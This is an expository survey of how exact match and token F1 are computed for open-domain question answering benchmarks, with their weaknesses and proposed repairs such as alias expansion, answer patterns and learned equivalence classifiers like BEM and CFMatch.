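# Why exact match and token F1 fail as measures of open-domain question answering quality

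## Open-domain question answering, its benchmarks and the two scores

Open-domain question answering is the task of answering factual questions on any subject without being told where to look. A typical question is "What is the capital of California?", and most answers are names, dates or numbers. Researchers compare systems on benchmarks, which are fixed lists of questions, each with one or more short answers that the benchmark's makers accept as correct. These are called reference answers, or "gold answers" in many papers. A program compares each answer a system gives, called the candidate answer, with the reference answers and computes a score from the words they share.

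Two such scores dominate the field. Exact match is 1 if the candidate is the same string as a reference answer, ignoring minor differences such as capitalization, and 0 otherwise. Token F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and gives partial credit for words the candidate shares with the reference. Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* that language researchers relied almost exclusively on these two scores. Dado, Carmel and Kurland (2026) still named them as the primary measures of most factual benchmarks in *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering*.

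Both scores take very little computation, and laboratories that run the same script on the same answers get the same results. But the scores compare words rather than meanings. Many correct answers therefore score poorly, and the scores don't distinguish true additions from false ones or reflect what the person asking wanted to find out. Researchers disagree on how to fix these problems, with proposals ranging from longer lists of reference answers to having a language model judge every claim in an answer.

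### Answering from documents and from memory

In reading comprehension, an older and narrower task, the system receives a question and a passage in which it has to find the answer. In open-domain question answering, it receives only the question. *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering* (Lee, Chang and Toutanova, 2019) treats the source of evidence as a choice for whoever builds the system, not as part of the task. The system in that paper had to search English Wikipedia, split into more than 13 million blocks of text, each with over 2,000 stretches of words that could in principle be the answer.

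*Towards Robust Evaluation* (Srivastava and Memon, 2024), a survey of datasets and scores, distinguishes three designs for question answering systems. In the most common, a retriever searches for documents that look relevant and a reader gets the answer from them. An extractive reader marks where the answer begins and ends in the text and copies that text. A generative reader writes the answer word by word and may use words that the documents do not contain. The second design has no reader and looks up answer phrases directly. The third has no retriever, and a language model answers from what its parameters retain from training.

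Today's language models answer open-domain questions in one of two ways. In closed-book answering, the model receives only the question. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program called a retriever first fetches documents and adds their text to the prompt. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) describes about the simplest form of RAG, in which the retriever ranks passages from Wikipedia and only the top one goes into the prompt. The study's retrievers included BM25, a standard formula that ranks text by the terms it shares with the question, and Contriever, a trained neural network. OpenAI's GPT-3 got about 35% of the study's questions right closed-book, and adding a passage from Contriever raised that by 7 percentage points. On questions about well-known people and places, though, retrieval sometimes made large models less accurate because the retrieved passage was misleading.

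The retrieval gain is the change in answer quality when the same model answers with retrieved documents instead of without them. It can be large. In *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Li, Khondaker and colleagues (2026) gave the small open-weight model Qwen3.5-9B ten documents per question. Its score rose from 29.6% to 57.2% on the benchmark Natural Questions, from 57.8% to 74.3% on TriviaQA and from 26.1% to 52.1% on PopQA. Each of these gains is a difference between two string scores, so a scoring flaw that affects answers with and without retrieval unequally distorts the estimated gain.

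### The four benchmarks

The four benchmarks that recur in this literature are the three just mentioned and HotpotQA. They differ in who wrote the questions, how many reference answers each question has, and which score their creators specified.

| Benchmark | Size | Reference answers for one question | Prescribed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, open version | 3,610 test questions | Short answers from up to five annotators | Exact match |
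| TriviaQA | 95,956 question-answer pairs | The quiz answer and its Wikipedia aliases | Exact match and token F1 |
| HotpotQA | 112,779 questions | One | Exact match and token F1 |
| PopQA | 14,282 questions | Every fitting entity in Wikidata | Containment match |

Natural Questions comes closest to real use. Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues (2019) built it from queries of eight words or more that several people had typed into Google within a short time. They filtered out most queries that were not questions and, of the rest, kept those with a Wikipedia page in the first five search results. An annotator then read the page and marked a long answer, usually a paragraph, and where possible a short answer within it, which could be one or more entities or a yes or no. Only 36% of the examples received a short answer.

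One annotator labeled each training question, and five labeled each development and test question. The five often disagreed. Four experts reviewed a sample of the short answers and rated 51% as correct, 33% as correct but debatable and 16% as wrong. To allow for this variety, Kwiatkowski and colleagues measured precision and recall in a way that accepts several answers, instead of scoring by string identity. They estimated that a person would reach 79% precision and 72% recall on the short answers.

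Open-domain researchers use a later, simpler version. Lee and colleagues kept only the questions with short answers, removed the Wikipedia page, and dropped every answer longer than five tokens (roughly, words), reasoning that long answers look more like snippets cut from a page than like standard answers. The official test questions were hidden, so they tested on the old development questions, which is why a question can have answers from as many as five people. A typical question is what the "zip" in "zip code" stands for, and its reference answer is "Zone Improvement Plan". Most reference answers are shorter than that, and the average length is 2.16 words, according to *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (2023). The five-token limit made the benchmark better suited to string comparison, presumably by removing the questions whose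 answers people word most freely.

Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) built *TriviaQA* by collecting questions and answers from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites, then looking for documents that contained the answers. The questions are long, averaging 14 words, and often contain many clues. One asks what the author of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* called his home in Hollywood (Ozcot). In a sample of 200 answers, about 93% were titles of Wikipedia articles. TriviaQA has an advantage over the other benchmarks here because it also accepts every alias that Wikipedia records for the article, so a candidate answer can use another name for the same person and still score. The remaining 7%, numbers and free phrases, have a single reference answer. For open-domain work, Joshi and colleagues also released an unfiltered set of 110,495 question-answer pairs, from which Lee and colleagues drew 11,313 test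 questions.

*HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) tests whether a system can combine facts from two Wikipedia articles. Crowd workers saw the opening paragraphs of two articles, one of which usually linked to the other, and wrote a question that needs both. One question is about the earlier band of the Mother Love Bone member who died just before the album "Apple" was released. One paragraph identifies the singer, and the other names his earlier band, Malfunkshun. Other questions compare two entities of the same kind, and some of these have yes-or-no answers. The only reference answer to each question is the one its writer gave, and these answers average 2.46 words.

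Yang and colleagues scored answers by exact match and token F1. They also had the workers mark the sentences a reader needs to answer each question, and scored systems on finding them. For a joint score, they multiplied answer precision by sentence precision, did the same for recall, and computed an F1 from the two products. The benchmark has two settings. In one, the system receives ten paragraphs, two of which are needed to answer the question. In the open-domain setting, it has to search the first paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles.

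*When Not to Trust Language Models* introduced PopQA, a dataset of questions generated from Wikidata, which stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object. Each question puts a subject into one of 16 templates, such as "In what city was [subject] born?" or "Who was the director of [subject]?". Because the questions in existing benchmarks are mostly about famous things, PopQA was designed to include subjects of very different fame, measured by monthly visits to their Wikipedia pages. The reference answers are all the objects that Wikidata lists for the question's subject and relation, and a prediction counts as correct if it contains one of them verbatim. GPT-3's closed-book answer "The Faculty was produced by Elizabeth Avellan and Robert Rodriguez" was marked correct because it contains the reference answer "Robert Rodriguez".

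The benchmarks also differ in whether the person asking wanted to know the answer. The people whose queries went into Natural Questions did not have the answer. Trivia authors already know it when they write, and Lee and colleagues pointed out that such questions, written without an information need, tend to contain hints that a real asker could not give. The HotpotQA workers could see the answer on their screens, and PopQA questions have no asker.

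### From two strings to a number

The usual script, which goes back to the dataset SQuAD, works through a benchmark as follows.

1. It normalises both strings. It puts them into lower case, deletes punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the", and reduces runs of spaces to one. It goes no further than that. "Napoleon's" turns into "napoleons", which is a different word from "napoleon", and "four" stays different from "4".

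2. For exact match (EM), it checks whether the normalised candidate is identical to a normalised reference answer. The result is 1 or 0.

3. For token F1, it splits both strings into words and counts three things: the p words of the candidate, the g words of the reference answer, and the m words that they share. Word order plays no part, and a repeated word counts as shared only as often as it occurs in both strings. Precision is m/p, the share of the candidate's words that the reference answer contains. Recall is m/g, the share of the reference answer's words that the candidate contains. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which simplifies to

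   F1 = 2m / (p + g)

   and is 0 when the strings have no word in common.

4. Where a question has several reference answers, it scores the candidate against each and keeps the highest result.

5. It averages over all questions. Papers mostly report the averages as percentages.

Two other scores use the same inputs. Containment match is 1 if a reference answer appears anywhere in the candidate, and 0 otherwise. Token recall is m/g from step 3, used alone. Neither score falls when the candidate contains extra words.

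An example from *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* shows how much the two scores can differ. The question is where the band One Direction are from, the reference answer is "London, England", and the candidate is "One Direction are from London, England". Normalisation turns the two answers into "london england" and "one direction are from london england", so g is 2, p is 6 and m is 2.

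| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | The two strings differ | 0 |
| Token F1 | 2 × 2 / (6 + 2) | 0.5 |
| Containment match | "london england" stands inside the candidate | 1 |
| Token recall | 2 / 2 | 1 |

The answer is as good as the reference, but its F1 is only 0.5 because of the extra words "One Direction are from". If the benchmark also listed plain "London", the candidate would score 2 × 1 / (6 + 1), or 0.29, against that reference, and the script would keep the higher score of 0.5. If the benchmark had only one other question and the system answered it with exactly the reference string, the system's overall exact match would be 50% and its token F1 75%.

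Short references make token F1 very sensitive to length. A candidate that contains the whole reference answer has m = g, so its score is 2g / (p + g). With a two-word reference, a correct sentence of twenty words scores 0.18. The example is shortened from a GPT-3.5 response that also mentioned the band's connection with Mullingar in Ireland, and the full response scored 0.36.

A candidate with an exact match of 1 also gets 1 on the other three scores, so average F1 can never fall below average exact match. For example, Yang and colleagues reported 25.2% exact match and 34.4% F1 for the first baseline system on HotpotQA when it searched all of Wikipedia. A score of 1 on another measure does not guarantee an exact match. "England, London" has the same words as the reference answer "London, England", so its F1 is 1, but its exact match and containment are 0 because the order differs. "London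 in England" has full recall and an F1 of 0.8, but its containment is also 0. Containment can also be too generous. A version that matches characters instead of whole words will find the reference answer "17" inside the year 1917.

### Two rules under one name

Published "exact match" scores may not be comparable, because some researchers use the term for the identity rule of step 2 and others use it for containment. Lee and colleagues used identity. So did Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, where a candidate is correct only if it is one of the reference answers. Dado and colleagues describe exact match as a test of whether the reference answer "exactly matches, or is fully contained" in the generated answer, and they measure it by containment. *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following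 Models for Question Answering* calls containment "Recall (Strict)" instead. Li and colleagues report "normalized exact string match" for Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA, which could mean either rule.

The choice matters most for language models that answer in sentences. On the One Direction example, the two rules give 0 and 1. A model that always replied in that style could score near zero in one paper and near the top in another, with the same answers and under the same column heading. A difference between two papers' exact match scores is therefore not evidence that their systems differ until one has checked which rule each paper used. From here on, "exact match" means identity after normalisation, and the other rule is called "containment".

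### Where the scores came from

Marking answers by machine has been difficult almost since large-scale evaluation of question answering began in the late 1990s at the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a US government-backed series of evaluations. Voorhees and Tice, who worked on these tests, suggested string patterns as an approximation for automatic marking. They warned in 2000, as Bulian and colleagues recall, that a program can hardly tell whether the difference between a new string and one already judged affects correctness. CuratedTREC, a benchmark built from those early questions, still gives its reference answers as patterns that cover several wordings.

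The two scores became standard through the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), a reading comprehension benchmark. In *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) had crowd workers write questions about Wikipedia paragraphs and highlight the answers in the text. Every answer is thus a span, a stretch of text copied from a passage that the system also receives. For each development and test question, at least two more workers highlighted an answer, with instructions to choose the shortest span that would do. Rajpurkar and colleagues cited as a benefit of the format that spans are easier to score than answers in free wording.

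The scores suited this setting well. The candidate and reference answers came from the same paragraph, so if it used one name for a person, both answers normally had that name with the same spelling. A system that could only copy could not add a claim of its own. Answers differed mainly in where the span began and ended, and token F1 gave partial credit when they overlapped. When Rajpurkar and colleagues scored one worker's answers against those of the others, they got 77.0% exact match and 86.8% F1. Most of the mismatches came from inessential words that one person included and another left out, as with "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough". Exact match gives that pair 0, while token F1 gives it 0.67, which is fair for a disagreement about where a phrase begins or ends.

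Open-domain researchers then adopted the scores along with the data. For the open version of Natural Questions, Lee and colleagues followed the evaluation scripts of DrQA, a 2017 system that answered questions from Wikipedia, and Kamalloo and colleagues describe the whole procedure as borrowed from reading comprehension. At first, extractive readers still copied spans, but from any of millions of passages, where the same person or place may go by a different name from the one the annotator saw. Generative models then replaced copied spans with text of their own. A language model that answers from memory has no passage from which to copy the reference answer's wording, and when it replies with a full sentence, exact match gives it 0 even if the answer is correct.

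## The case for keeping string matching and repairing the answer key

Many researchers use string matching even though they know it rejects some correct answers, because it costs almost nothing to run, gives the same answer the same score every time, and does not depend on another model. They also blame most of its errors on the answer key, which often lists only one or two of many acceptable wordings. If they are right, the remedy is to add the missing answers to the key and keep string matching.

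### What string scores offer

*Matter to Mechanism* (2026) makes the case most plainly, though it concerns AI systems that propose hypotheses in materials research, not question answering. This benchmark computes its main scores with fixed programs instead of a model judge (a language model prompted to grade answers), for three reasons. A program returns the same score for the same input, even when the available model versions change. A researcher can inspect the calculation to see why a system did badly. Programs also cost very little to run. The paper estimates that a judge would cost $150 to $400 for one pass over 2,645 hypotheses, while its programs take under 90 seconds on an ordinary processor. Judging a two-word answer costs less than judging a hypothesis, but exact match is still cheaper, and a laboratory tuning a system may score it hundreds of times.

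Judges also change and become unavailable. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay grading, notes that many model names are aliases, which a provider can redirect to a different model. To catch such changes, the study had every judge score the same 12 essays at three points during data collection. One judge, Sonnet 4, refused all 12 after its provider restricted access partway through. Exact match doesn't depend on a provider's model, so anyone who has a system's answers and the scoring script from 2019 can still compute the 2019 score.

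A different judge may also give a different result. *Return or Revise?* (2026) compared two ways of training a system to decide when to revise a draft answer. With BM25 as the retriever, one beat the other by 0.23 points under the main judge and by 0.38 under a second. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026) found that switching judges changed the absolute scores for faithfulness (the degree to which an answer says only what its documents support) but not the ranking of their main systems. They report exact match and token F1 alongside the judged scores.

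Random variation in a single judge is a weaker argument for string scores. *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark whose answers are lists, re-scored three models' answers five times each with the same judge. Between 10% and 14% of the 9,045 items changed score at least once, but the changes largely cancelled out, and no model's total varied by more than 0.0017 on a scale from 0 to 1.

A fixed formula also doesn't guarantee that scores can be compared across papers. *LLM-FACETS* (2026) notes that published values of BLEU, a word-overlap score for translations, are not comparable because programs differ in how they split words and treat capitals. Exact match has a similar problem because of the two rules that share its name. *A Single Pass Captures the Gain of Document Assessment in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) adds a third, which accepts an answer if it contains the reference answer or the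 reference answer contains it, so "England" would pass where the reference answer is "London, England".

A judge may be too weak in some languages, whereas string matching needs no knowledge of the language. *LoraxBench* (2025), which covers 20 languages of Indonesia, scored open questions both by containment and with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. It found similar trends across languages and models with the two methods, but questioned whether a judge is reliable in languages with little training text.

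### Current use, and a benchmark that kept exact match

String scores were still common in late 2026. *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs* (2026) measures factual accuracy by exact match on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and justifies choosing TriviaQA by noting that many of its questions have a fairly well-defined short answer. *Learning to Retrieve via Reinforcement Learning in Embedding Space* (2026) reports exact match and token F1 on all four benchmarks described above, and also uses F1 as a training reward. Li and colleagues used string matching for the established benchmarks, "following prior work", and used a judge only for their own benchmark, whose reference answers are free text. They acknowledged that they had not checked that judge against human graders.

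In *ReCoQA*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared exact match with a language model as judge. Their benchmark has 29,270 questions about homes in eight Chinese cities, which a system answers by querying a database and a map service. One question is how many second-hand housing complexes for sale lie within a kilometre of a certain hospital. Four language models answered the test questions, and GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, judged the responses.

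| Model | Exact match (%) | Model judge (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B A3B | 82.60 | 82.29 |
| GLM4.5-Air | 73.36 | 73.09 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 69.89 | 69.92 |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.07 | 66.84 |

The two methods rank the models identically, and the largest gap is about nine questions in a test set of roughly 2,900. Zhang and colleagues examined the disagreements and found that the judge made two recurring errors. It rejected complete lists of places if their order differed from the reference, and it accepted answers to "how many" questions that listed the items without giving the number. They concluded that exact match was the more reliable measure for their data.

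That conclusion suits the data, because ReCoQA's answers are precise database values, such as an average price of 94664.25, a count of 40 or the name of a shopping mall exactly as stored. Such answers have few legitimate variants, so a judge has few wrongly rejected answers to correct and can otherwise only add mistakes. Both reported errors also look like ones a clearer prompt could reduce. ReCoQA is good evidence for exact match where the answer is a data value, but little evidence about questions whose answers people word in several ways.

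Some researchers keep exact match as a first step. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) accepts any search answer that matches a reference and sends only mismatches to a judge. *Inside-Out* (2025) uses the same order to save calls to the judge model. This approach relies on exact match seldom accepting a wrong answer. It recovers correct answers that are worded differently from the reference, but it again depends on a judge.

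### How much error a comparison can stand

One can defend string scores without believing they are accurate. In *QUASAR*, Dhingra, Mazaitis and Cohen (2017) applied exact match and token F1 to 43,000 trivia questions and called the metrics "far from perfect". Their human testers lost points for typing "0" where the key had "zero". Dhingra et al. added, however, that comparisons between systems might still be meaningful. The idea is that a flawed key lowers every system's score by about the same amount, so the differences between systems remain even when the absolute scores are too low.

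In 2017, people scored 60.6% on those questions and the best program scored 28.5%, a gap too large to be explained by mismatches such as "0" and "zero". Researchers now often argue over much smaller differences. Li and colleagues say their method's gains on standard benchmarks are often below one point. When differences are that small, the defence works only if scoring against the key is almost equally fair to all the compared systems, including those that word their answers differently.

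### Adding aliases

The "0" and "zero" case can also be repaired by putting both in the key. In *What's in a Name?*, Si, Zhao and Boyd-Graber (2021) automated this for names by looking up each reference answer in Freebase, a large database of entities and facts, and adding every alias recorded there. For "Sun Life Stadium", this added "Joe Robbie Stadium", "Pro Player Park", "Dolphins Stadium" and others. The scoring script stayed the same. On the question of who runs Apple, the original key had only "Timothy Donald Cook", so the answer "Tim Cook" scored 0 before the alias was added and 1 afterward.

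Si and colleagues tested the longer keys on a system that retrieved Wikipedia passages and copied an answer from them.

| Benchmark | Answers per question, original key | Answers per question, expanded key | Exact match, original key (%) | Exact match, expanded key (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 1.74 | 13.04 | 34.9 | 36.4 |
| TriviaQA | 1.00 | 14.03 | 49.9 | 54.7 |
| SQuAD | 1.00 | 5.60 | 18.9 | 19.6 |

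Si and colleagues' 4.8-point gain on TriviaQA came from accepting the Wikipedia aliases that come with the dataset, so papers that already accept those aliases would not see this gain. On Natural Questions, where the aliases were new, the gain was 1.5 points.

Adding aliases to an answer key can only raise a score, and a key that listed every possible string would give every system 100%. Si and colleagues therefore checked by hand 50 answers per benchmark that were marked wrong before the aliases were added and right afterward. They agreed with the change in 48 cases for Natural Questions, 47 for SQuAD and all 50 for TriviaQA. One debatable case was "Rufus" as the performer of "Tell Me Something Good", where the reference answer was "Rufus and Chaka Khan".

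The aliases did worse when Si and colleagues used them to find extra training passages. Of 50 SQuAD passages found through aliases, 16 were wrong. The method is flawed because an entity's alias list is the same whatever the question. For example, one SQuAD question asks for the semi-official nickname of Everton football club, "the people's club". The database lists "Everton F. C." as another name for the same entity, but that name doesn't answer the question.

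The larger limit is that many answers have no listed aliases. Freebase or Wikipedia had aliases for 88% of TriviaQA's reference answers, 72% of those in Natural Questions and 32% of those in SQuAD. Numbers and descriptive phrases mostly have no entry to look up, and Si and colleagues left them to future work. They also cite a 2020 competition in which human graders rated nearly a third of the mismatched answers as definitely or possibly correct. For a system with 35% exact match, that would add about 20 points, far more than aliases recovered. Looking up aliases also takes computing resources, so *CFMatch* (2024), which trains a small model to grade answers, makes the step optional.

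### Writing patterns instead of strings

Answer patterns, an older repair, can handle dates and numbers. The organisers of the TREC evaluations had judged documents for years and could reuse those judgments because every document has an identifier. Answers have no identifiers, and TREC's *Question Answering Collections* notes that different systems very seldom return exactly the same string. TREC therefore published answer patterns as "a partial solution", following the method Voorhees and Tice had described in *Building a Question Answering Test Collection*.

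The patterns are regular expressions, each of which describes a set of strings. A pattern for the question of when Lenin died could be `(January 21|21 January),? 1924`. The vertical bar means "or" and the question mark makes the comma optional, so the pattern accepts four ways of writing the date. Each line of TREC's 2004 file contains a question number and a pattern, and a question can have several lines.

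Lin (2005), in *Evaluation of Resources for Question Answering Evaluation*, measured how well the patterns reproduced the verdicts of TREC's human assessors. He ranked 67 sets of submitted answers from 2002 and 75 from 2003 by pattern matching, then compared the rankings with the official ones using Kendall's τ, which ranges from −1 (reversed order) to 1 (identical order). The values were 0.82 for 2002 and 0.81 for 2003. Researchers generally consider 0.8 good, but TREC's organisers aim for 0.9.

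Lin found that the patterns missed some correct answers and accepted some answers that the cited document did not support. For example, one system correctly named Jack Johnson as the first black heavyweight champion but cited a document that does not contain this fact. Accepting unsupported answers matters less on today's benchmarks, which do not require a supporting document.

Such keys also depend on which systems contributed answers. TREC compiled its patterns and its lists of supporting documents from participants' submissions. Lin simulated a newcomer by deleting one participant's contributions from the document lists and scoring that participant again. The best entry of 2003 fell from 64.9% to 44.6% and from first place to seventh. The experiment changed only the document lists, but patterns built from known answers could disadvantage a new system in the same way, by omitting wordings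 that no earlier system had used.

### Collecting more reference answers

The best evidence that the answer key is at fault comes from researchers who want to replace string-based scores. Bulian and colleagues used token F1 to score three systems on SQuAD, first against one reference answer per question and then against all the references for each question, which numbered three on average and six at most. They also had people judge whether the systems' answers were as good as a reference.

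| System | Token F1, one reference | Token F1, all references | Correct according to people (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 73.3 | 80.8 | 83.3 |
| XLNet | 86.6 | 94.2 | 96.7 |
| Luke | 87.3 | 95.0 | 96.8 |

Adding reference answers closed at least three quarters of the gap between F1 and human judgment, but exact match stayed 7 to 12 points below human judgment even with every reference.

However, this repair suits SQuAD because its annotators all copy from one paragraph and so seldom need a name that the paragraph does not contain. Si and colleagues observe that annotators for Natural Questions may mark "Lenin" or "Chairman Lenin", but nobody expects them to write out "Vladimir Ilyich Ulyanov". Bulian and colleagues add that annotation is expensive and brings diminishing returns, since the full set of correct answers may be very large.

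Quantities show how many correct answers a key may need to list. Lin's example is the population of Nigeria, which newspapers round to the nearest million, quote from a census or project forward. Bulian and colleagues cite a sea-level rise forecast whose reference answer is "50–140 cm". The candidate "0.5–1.4 m" gives the same range but has an F1 of 0. It is also hard to list every form of a name. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) lists ways a model might write "Federal Bureau of Investigation", including "the Federal Bureau of Investigations (FBI)". Exact match would reject that answer even if the key had both the full name and "FBI", because the answer has an extra "s" and gives both names together.

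### Asking for short answers

Researchers can also leave the answer key unchanged and restrict the model's answers. *Retriever-Free Retrieval* (2026) requires the model to answer Natural Questions with a phrase of at most five words, in line with the benchmark's limit on reference answers. A model that would have written "One Direction are from London, England" then has reason to write "London, England", which gets full marks on both exact match and token F1, although the model knows no more than before. The limit also leaves little room for additional claims, true or false, that string matching could not assess.

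This removes a penalty for wordiness but doesn't help with aliases or units, and it works only for questions that have a short answer. *Retriever-Free Retrieval* could compute exact match for only 334 of its 500 Natural Questions items because the others had no short reference answer, and it also used a model judge.

The prompt also creates a format that users rarely see. People who ask an assistant a factual question usually get a sentence or a paragraph, and a test of five-word answers does not cover what else that text contains. Even the central fact may differ, since *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) reports that a model's answer to a short question can conflict with what it writes on the same point in a long response.

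## The case for comparing meanings instead of strings

Longer answer keys, patterns and word limits all still score a candidate answer by the words it shares with a reference answer. Bulian and colleagues argue that this scoring rule is wrong. Adding reference answers can help a correct answer in unusual words get credit, but it can't catch a wrong answer that closely resembles a right one. Bulian and colleagues would instead judge whether the candidate serves the person asking at least as well as the reference answer does.

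### Where shared words mislead

They support this with examples from SQuAD. The questions here are shortened.

| Question | Reference answer | Candidate answer | Token F1 | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How are NP and co-NP believed to be related? | NP is not equal to co-NP | P is not equal to NP | 0.84 | No |
| Which types of teachers are retiring the most? | secondary school teachers | secondary school | 0.80 | Yes |
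| Besides sunny days, what is typical of Southern California's weather? | infrequent rain | rain | 0.67 | No |
| How far will sea levels rise from 1990 to 2100? | 50–140 cm | 0.5–1.4 m | 0 | Yes |
| Did Tesla graduate from the university? | no | He never graduated from the university | 0 | Yes |

NP, co-NP and P are classes of computational problems. The candidate answer shares five of its six words with the reference answer but is about a different pair of classes. No F1 cut-off sorts these five pairs correctly, because any cut-off high enough to reject the NP answer also rejects "secondary school" and both answers that score 0.

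"Secondary school" is acceptable only because the question already mentions teachers. If the question had asked about schools, the two answers would mean different things. Occasionally the passage matters too. "Queen Bees" can stand for "women" in answer to who Tesla thought would run the world, because the passage uses it as a metaphor. The date can also matter. "February 2022" and "4 months ago" are the same answer to a question about the last Olympics only in June 2022. Token F1 can't account for any of this because its only inputs are the two answers.

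Whether one answer can stand in for another also depends on which is the reference. "Rain" is a poor substitute for "infrequent rain" because it drops the important word, but if "rain" were the reference, "infrequent rain" would improve on it. F1 is the same in both cases because swapping p and g doesn't change 2m / (p + g), and exact match is symmetric too.

Bulian and colleagues also object to F1's partial credit. An answer that scores 0.6 isn't necessarily twice as correct as one that scores 0.3, and an average F1 of 60% doesn't mean that 60% of the answers are correct. When they had people rate answers, every band of F1 above 0 contained a sizeable share of acceptable ones. The cut-off that best reproduced the raters' verdicts was only 0.2, and a candidate containing the whole reference answer scores above that until it is about nine times as long as the reference. F1 therefore agreed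 best with people when it was used as little more than a test for some overlap.

### A definition of answer equivalence

In place of word overlap, Bulian and colleagues define a relation that they call answer equivalence. Given the question and the passage, a candidate is a good answer in place of the reference if it meets two conditions:

1. It contains at least the relevant information in the reference answer and omits none of it.
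2. It adds no misleading information and no excessive superfluous information.

A candidate answer earns full credit even if it differs from the reference by adding relevant information or leaving out something misleading that the reference contains.

To collect judgments, they showed raters the question, the Wikipedia passage, the reference answer as the "first answer" and the candidate as the "second answer". The raters then answered up to four yes-or-no questions:

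1. Is the second answer completely different?
2. Would it give the asker at least the same information, with nothing important missing and nothing misleading or superfluous added?
3. Does it remove important information?
4. Does it add misleading or excessive superfluous information?

Raters stopped once they answered yes to question 1 or 2. A candidate counted as equivalent only if the rater answered no to question 1 and yes to question 2. If both answers were no, questions 3 and 4 recorded what was wrong with the candidate. An earlier, shorter version of question 2 had confused raters, so Bulian and colleagues spelled out the conditions and avoided the word "equivalence", which people might interpret differently.

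The resulting dataset has 23,260 ratings of 17,655 combinations of question, passage, reference and candidate. Two ratings of the same combination agreed 92% of the time, so people can apply the definition fairly consistently. However, all the questions come from SQuAD and all the candidates are spans copied from the passage, so the dataset has none of the free-form sentences that language models now write.

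An answer can also be correct without being equivalent to the reference. *CFMatch* gives the example of a question about when the Golden State Warriors won the NBA championship, with "2015, 2017" as the reference. The answer "2022" is a correct year but not equivalent, and Bulian and colleagues deliberately reward only equivalent answers. Comparing meanings removes the need to list every wording of an answer, but the answer key must still contain every distinct answer.

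### A classifier trained on the ratings

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so Bulian and colleagues trained a classifier, BERT matching (BEM), to predict them. It starts from BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters, which is small by current standards. BEM takes a single string containing the candidate answer, the reference answer and the question, separated by markers, and outputs the probability that the two answers are equivalent. It accepts the candidate if this probability exceeds 0.5. Bulian and colleagues expected this task to be easier than question answering because the classifier only has to compare two answers, not find one.

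They tested BEM and other scores against the human verdicts on SQuAD questions kept out of training.

| Score | Agreement with human verdicts (%) |
|---|---|
| Exact match | 54.7 |
| BERTScore | 70.3 |
| Token F1, cut-off 0.5 | 76.0 |
| Token F1, tuned cut-off | 82.9 |
| BEM, symmetrised | 84.6 |
| BEM | 89.7 |

BERTScore measures how similar two texts are in a language model's internal representation, without training on equivalence judgments. It did worse than F1, so a general measure of similar meaning is not enough. Making BEM symmetric, so that it no longer matters which answer is the reference, lowered its score by five points. This suggests the asymmetry is common enough in real answers to affect the results. Including the question made less difference. In a separate test on one system's answers, BEM scored 90.7% with the question and 89.3% without it. Adding the passage as well lowered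 the score to 89.5%, perhaps because few training examples depended on it.

Bulian and colleagues included only candidates that exact match had already rejected, so its 54.7% is the share that people rejected too. The table covers only these candidates, and the differences are smaller across whole benchmarks. Over all SQuAD development questions, BEM gave the system XLNet 96.0% with every reference answer available, close to the human figure of 96.7%, and 92.1% with only one. That drop is about half the size of token F1's, so BEM helps most when there are few reference answers, though it also benefits from having more.

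BEM's performance on other kinds of questions is less certain. Bulian and colleagues checked 300 answers to Natural Questions that exact match had rejected and agreed with BEM on 87%, but these too were copied spans. *CFMatch* reports a much worse result on ROPES, a dataset about causes and effects, using answers written by the language model Flan-T5 XL. BEM disagreed with human judgments on 702 of 1,688 answers, while F1 with a cut-off of 0.5 disagreed on 51. BEM accepted "less" for "more", "Thursday" for "Wednesday" and "planet B" for "planet A". These words occur in similar contexts, so a language model can treat them as similar in meaning, while plain string comparison rejects such pairs. Bulian and colleagues themselves found that BEM generally accepts answers that add specific details, such as a middle name, even though a generative model may have invented them.

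### Smaller classifiers with written rules

*CFMatch* attributes part of this failure to loosely defined training data and takes its rules from professional quiz judges. Its sources include the television show *Jeopardy!* and the guidelines of National Academic Quiz Tournaments, which runs quiz competitions. Under the rule on specificity, "Europe" is too vague an answer to where the Eiffel Tower stands if the reference answer is "France", but acceptable if the reference is "Europe". Other rules cover aliases, numbers, extra detail and correct answers missing from the reference answers.

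The classifier is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the sum into a probability. Its features are the words of the candidate, reference and question, together with token F1, precision and recall. It can learn to combine word overlap with clues from the question instead of applying the same cut-off to every question. The team trained it on Bulian and colleagues' training examples, its own ROPES verdicts and 3,989 examples that GPT-4 wrote to illustrate the rules. The model is smaller than a megabyte. It scored 10,210 answers in 14 seconds, while a BERT classifier without a graphics processor took 98 minutes.

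The same team also ran tests on 371 *Jeopardy!* responses on which the show's first ruling had been disputed. *CFMatch* agreed with the final ruling on 36.4% of them, and exact match on 31.5%. About 68% of the responses were correct, so a program that accepted every response would have done much better. The set is deliberately hard, so we can infer little from it about ordinary questions, but it does show that writing down the rules is easier than training a small classifier to apply them.

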